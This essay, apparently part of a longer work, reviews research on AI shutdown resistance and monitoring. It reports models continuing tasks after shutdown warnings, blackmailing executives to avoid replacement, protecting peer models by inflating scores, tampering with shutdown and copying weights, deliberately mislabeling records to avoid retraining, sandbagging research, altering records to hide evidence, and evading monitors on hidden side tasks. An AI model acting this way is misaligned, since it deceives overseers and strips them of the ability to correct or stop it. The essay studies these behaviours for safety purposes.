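The agents in OpenAI's July incident showed little sign of resisting when Hugging Face cut them off, but the incident wasn't a designed test. In designed tests, researchers have put models in situations where following instructions would lead to their own shutdown or another model's. Researchers have also planted misbehaviour in records of AI work and counted how often an AI monitor noticed it. To stop a runaway quickly, people need both a monitor that alerts them and a system that lets them shut it down.

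### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would resist being unplugged, because it could not pursue the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that would not resist. The robot is designed to serve a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. It can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

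Suppose the robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, a person who knows what they want will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units on average. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person will press it only if the plan is bad. If the robot were certain that the plan was good, waiting would be worth no more than acting.

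The robot can't always trust the person to be rational, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e units, which is better than acting as long as e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure of its plan, acting is worth 9 units and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so the person has to be wrong less than 5% of the time for waiting to be better. The more confident the robot is, the less human error it takes to make disabling the switch look worthwhile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but that with a fallible person it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

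A designer could therefore make a machine safer to switch off by making it less certain of its estimate of what people want. An error could undo this by giving the machine too much confidence in a wrong estimate. Today's models also don't work this way, since they have no explicit estimate of anyone's preferences.

Philosophers have also made the opposing argument more precise. Elliott Thornley considered an agent that can press a shutdown button, make it less likely that somebody else presses it, or leave it alone. Under six assumptions, most of them about consistent preferences, he proved that the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers what would happen if it kept running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the proof leaves out agents that care about the request itself. His dog, for example, would rather eat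 something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. He adds that an AI system may have several goals, and that a catastrophe would badly set back some of them, such as human welfare. To conclude that such a system would still resist shutdown, one would have to assume a good deal about its goals.

### Models that kept working after a shutdown warning

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive test so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the researchers warned each model that its next request would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

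When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they specified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate dropped to 2% only when they said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were trying to finish the maths. They ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeating it 1,000 times for each version of the instructions (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*).

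| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure exaggerates the resistance, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Some of the models counted as failing were trying to hand in their answers early or save their work. Two other models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs with the clearest instructions. A perfect score over 1,000 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would matter for a company that runs millions of agents.

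The model's written reasoning also supports this interpretation. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply immediately, its reasoning raised the possibility that dealing with the shutdown message was the real puzzle. Failures were fewer after an advance warning, but 89% of them included this idea. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare the model to a player in an escape room who hears an announcement that picking up the key will end the game.

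Critics who replied to them on the forum LessWrong largely accepted the data but disagreed that it was reassuring. They argued that finishing a task is exactly the kind of reason Omohundro expected would make machines resist shutdown, and that almost any task can supply it. A model need not value its own survival to resist, because it could work out in each session that staying on helps with whatever it is doing. One critic also thought the warning in the 84% version was clear enough, since a person who had agreed to give up their pen if somebody came to take it during a quiz would not normally hide it.

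The main question is whether people can control a model's goals through its instructions. A single sentence was enough here, which makes the problem look manageable, but that sentence had to mention shutdown. A defender of the study conceded that a general instruction to obey the user's intentions probably would not have worked, because the model did not know what the user intended in such a strange situation. Developers would have to foresee each conflict between a task and a limit, and in July OpenAI did not foresee what its agents would do about impossible tasks.

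Rajamanoharan and Nanda think their results are more relevant to accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to harm nobody intended, than to a model with its own agenda. That makes shutdown resistance less sinister, but it fits the accidental runaway argument well, which requires only a mistake in the system's instructions and a system that carries on regardless.

The explanation may not cover every case. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, most models still blackmailed a company executive to avoid replacement when they had no explicit goal and the new model would have had the same aims as the old one. Anthropic could not tell how far this came from a desire for self-preservation, and suspected that faulty reasoning and distrust of the scenario also contributed. But *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that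 such behaviour came largely from prompts stressing how important the model's goal was. It almost disappeared when the researchers removed that language, which companies almost never use in their own prompts.

Thorstad objects that Schlatter's team studied one task in which nothing serious was at stake, and that after clearer instructions the problem was mostly limited to one model out of thirteen. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results. But the clearer instructions worked because the models gave them more weight than their task. A misaligned general AI might not do so, and tests on models that do can't show how it would respond.

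### Models that protected other models

In spring 2026, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses published a different kind of test. According to Kahn, they placed seven leading models, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and three Chinese companies, in a fictional AI company. Each model had to assess another model's work or manage the files holding that model's weights. If the tested model did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down.

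All seven models acted to prevent another model's shutdown at significant rates, though nobody had asked them to. The researchers call this peer preservation. Some models raised the peer's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Others tampered with the shutdown mechanism or copied the peer's weights to another server. Some graded honestly when they thought people were watching and altered the results when they thought nobody was.

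The highest rates came from two Gemini models. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights in up to 97% of trials. All seven models also protected ones that had been uncooperative, though less strongly. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights even when it ran in the software that companies use to build real agents.

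These figures come from scenarios that the researchers built to create a conflict, and some of the figures are the highest from any version of the test. They do not measure how often such conflicts arise in a company. Still, it is hard to explain the results as an attempt to finish the task, because the models failed at their task in order to protect the other model. The prompts also did not contain the language about important goals that DeepMind had blamed for blackmail.

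Song said her team does not know the cause. The models may have been playing a role, imitating loyalty in human writing, or overgeneralising from their training against causing harm. Kahn adds that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude promises that the company will try to preserve its old models' weights, which could suggest to Claude that deleting a model is bad. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* treats protecting other models as a third stage, after models that try to preserve themselves and agents that turn to blackmail or espionage when threatened with replacement. These stages organise the findings but do not establish that one leads to the next.

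Mutual containment depends on monitors reporting what they find, and peer preservation threatens that. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports researchers' warning that AI agents could become reluctant to flag failures or recommend shutdowns. A falsified score is worse than no score, because it leads the people in charge to think that nothing is wrong.

Claude Haiku 4.5's response would do much less damage. It refused openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its colleague deserved an appeal. Staff can overrule an open refusal or give the job to another system. They could also keep a monitor from learning what its report will lead to, which would remove much of its reason to falsify the report.

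### How often monitors catch planted misbehaviour

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, gives unusually detailed figures for the company's internal monitor. The monitor was an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, which read the records of coding agents that staff were using and looked for sabotage and other misaligned actions. Anthropic tested it on four sets of planted attacks.

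| Planted attacks | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks in simulated work sessions | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks written by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks from a group of outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real work sessions edited by hand to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

The small test sets leave the supervisor's true miss rate uncertain. A supervisor that caught all 37 attacks could still miss up to about 8% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. For one that caught five out of five, the limit is 45%. The test on 187 subtle attacks is therefore the most informative, and in that test the supervisor missed about one in eleven.

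In daily use, the supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and each check also covered everything the agent had already done in that session. If it picked 10% of actions at random, a bad action followed by 20 others in the same session would have an 89% chance of being reviewed, but the last action of a session would have a 10% chance. The monitors did not cover all of Anthropic's internal uses, and they did not cover customers at all. This does not meet the condition that monitors cover everything that matters.

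The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discarded the common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 of the full records. Anthropic had tested the supervisor, but not the filter or the whole chain from bad action to human response. If the filter wrongly discarded one real attack in five, for example, the share of subtle attacks that reached the summaries would fall from 91% to 73%. The checks also happened after the agent had acted, so they could help people notice a problem sooner but could not prevent the first harm.

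People approving actions in real time were not a strong backup. Anthropic judged that its staff reviewed commands weakly, probably because almost every request was harmless and people had stopped looking closely. Most staff let agents make code changes without asking. Effective containment requires false alarms to be rare enough that people keep responding, and this is some evidence of how quickly attention fades.

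Axios reports a much worse result, which it also attributes to Anthropic's work on the risks of Opus 4.6. The monitor missed half of 40 specially designed attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The February report's section on testing the supervisor does not contain this result. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public one, so the result may come from a later version.

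The two sets of figures can both be right, because a monitor's score depends on how hard the planted attacks are. The second test is also evidence that running the same monitor again does little to catch a fault it cannot recognise. The 12 remaining attacks were caught in some trials but not in others, so the average chance of catching an attack in one trial was between 23% and 47%. If misses were independent from trial to trial, even a 23% chance would have let only about 3 of the 40 attacks through all ten trials, but 20 got through.

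METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system, according to Axios, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Anthropic has fixed some of them. Such an attack is a better test than a fixed set of examples, since outsiders can think of faults that the designers did not. But it is slower, and the company would have to repeat it whenever its models or monitors changed.

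OpenAI recommends a review system to customers who use its coding agent. In this system, a second model checks risky actions before they happen and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI later ran it on some records of the July agents' misbehaviour and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company calls these experiments preliminary.

This reviewer was not running in July, so the agents had not been trying to get past it. OpenAI also chose the records knowing that they contained an attack, so the result does not measure how often the reviewer would raise false alarms on ordinary research. The result still shows that the July behaviour was easy enough for another model to recognise, and that the main failure was having no such reviewer in place. Blocking would also have removed the need for staff to decide whether to stop a test. In June, staff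 saw evidence of misuse and let the test continue.

### Finding a fault in the model itself

Some tests look for a fault in the model instead of a single bad action. Anthropic has trained or instructed models to misbehave and then checked whether its auditing methods could identify them. In one exercise, an AI auditor working alone found the planted behaviour in 7 of 10 models. In another, a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and accused neither of the two normal ones.

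In one of the three faults that the AI auditor missed, a model quietly held back effort on research, which looks much like a lack of ability. This is among the worst faults to miss in automated AI research, because it could slow safety work without any single action that a monitor would flag. The results helped support the case that Opus 4.6 was safe, but the models in these exercises were weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic worked hard to make the fault difficult to find in only one exercise.

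It is harder to know how many faults a monitor misses when nobody planted them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an AI monitor to count cheating in its own evaluations and compared the results with cases that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor could have missed some cases, the institute treats its counts as lower bounds. In one case, a model faced a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, and it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no damage.

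### Whether a different model would notice

Several monitors are much better than one only if they miss different things. In early 2026, Anthropic found few signs that its models judge one another leniently. When the models graded work they knew was their own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 modestly favoured itself on ambiguous questions, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference. In a few small trials, a model monitoring another copy of itself did not take the opportunity to overlook that copy's misbehaviour. However, another Claude model graded most of those trials.

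A larger experiment found a serious problem that those checks had not revealed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave AI judges 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on moral grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help run mass surveillance. The judges only had to decide whether the model had followed the instruction, and in every case it had not. The prompt added that the developer would use records marked as non-compliant to train such behaviour out of future models.

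Claude judges often gave the wrong answer, apparently on purpose. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 86% of its judgements. That rate fell to 17% when the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the correct label would reinforce the refusals, and was 28% when they stated no consequence. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74% to 3% with the same reversal. The records were the same each time, so the judges must have been responding to how the developer would use the label. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledged the refusal and then argued that an honest label would do harm.

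Models from other companies gave the wrong label in only 1% to 14% of cases. But the researchers chose records about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and did not search as hard for issues that might sway the other models. They warn against reading the result as a ranking. The result also does not show whether the Claude models were favoring a fellow Claude model or agreeing with the values behind its refusal.

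In another experiment from the same article, the pattern is nearly reversed. A fictional founder closing his company asked an AI assistant to help with paperwork, and carrying out some of his requests would hide a suspicious payment to himself. The table compares how often eight models gave the wrong label with how often they altered records in ways that could hide evidence against him.

| Model | Wrong label on a refusal | Altered the founder's records |
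|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12% | 100% |

The second column is based on 90 judgements per model and the third on 20 runs, so small differences mean little. The third column also measures what a model does as an assistant, and a model that helps to hide a payment might still report another model for hiding one. Despite these limits, the table supports Drexler's preference for varied systems. All four Claude models gave wrong labels most of the time, so a panel of Claude judges would often have agreed on the wrong answer. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11% of cases. Even if Mythos Preview was also wrong in all of those cases, comparing the two models' labels would have exposed about 87% of Mythos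 Preview's wrong labels.

The table also shows that models from different companies can share a fault. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 come from three companies in two countries, and all of them altered the records in most runs. A developer choosing monitors would therefore have to test them for shared faults, and such tests cover only the faults that somebody has thought of.

Lynch and colleagues cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 86% to 7% by using a stricter definition of compliance, mostly because the model declined to give a usable label in 76% of cases. Under the original definition, an explicit option to decline also reduced wrong labels, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave them 27% of the time. When a monitor declines to answer, people at least know they need to check for themselves. It may be better to give the monitor no stake in the result, for instance by not telling it what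 its labels are for. The 28% rate of wrong labels without a stated consequence suggests that this would help but not solve the problem.

### When the watched model is ahead of its monitor

The first general AI might have no equally capable system to monitor it, so the results would matter most if they held for monitors weaker than the system they watch. Most of the tests did not use a weaker monitor. Opus 4.5 caught the simple attacks every time, but it was more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote them. In the company's daily use, however, Opus 4.5 monitored Opus 4.6, which was one generation ahead.

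Anthropic wrote in its broader risk report of the same month that monitors based on Opus 4.5 were more effective than its earlier ones, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and then Sonnet 4. This suggests that updating monitors helps, but it also implies that a monitor left unchanged would become relatively weaker as the models it watched improved. If a feedback runaway shortened the time between model generations, the company would have to build, test and install each new monitor in that shorter time.

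VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 completed a hidden side task without alerting an automated monitor in 18% of attempts when it could reason at length first. Anthropic called this an improved ability in one document and used the same figure in another to argue that a model with hidden goals would almost certainly be caught. The two interpretations differ partly over how many times a harmful plan would have to evade the monitor. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance, a plan that needed five successes in a row would work about once in 5,000 attempts, while a plan that needed only one would work about once in six. The 40 planted attacks that Axios describes suggest that successes may not be independent, in which case a model that found one reliable gap could keep using it.

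Anthropic was confident largely because models do their hardest thinking in writing, where a monitor can read it. The company estimated that Opus 4.6, without writing out its reasoning, could solve half of the maths problems that take a person about three minutes. A model that limited would struggle to plan a long sabotage without writing the plan out. The July incident is consistent with this. OpenAI found that the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated scorer, and that their attempts to alter records did not affect the logs OpenAI's monitors read.

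This advantage may not last. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on interviews with 25 experts. The report examines how AI systems could become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. Harder investigations would directly increase the time to unplug, because staff who can't reconstruct what a system did will take longer to trace a fault.

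Anthropic had already identified one weakness of the monitors in February. If a model had an obvious way to hold back effort on research, it might do so without reasoning about it in writing, and the monitors would have nothing to detect.

An accidental fault might stay easy to see even if models no longer needed to think in writing, because the model would have no reason to conceal it. But people trying to contain a more capable system would then be relying on it having no reason to hide, since they could no longer count on it being unable to.

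Anthropic argued that an employee or a monitor would probably notice a dangerous plan spreading among hundreds of copies of its model over a few days, and that most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible. In July, OpenAI took 11.5 days to notice its agents' second escape to the internet, although it had far fewer monitors running then than it does now. Anthropic's estimate also depends on progress being gradual. Its report lists conditions under which its reasoning would stop applying to future models, such as training a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the previous one.
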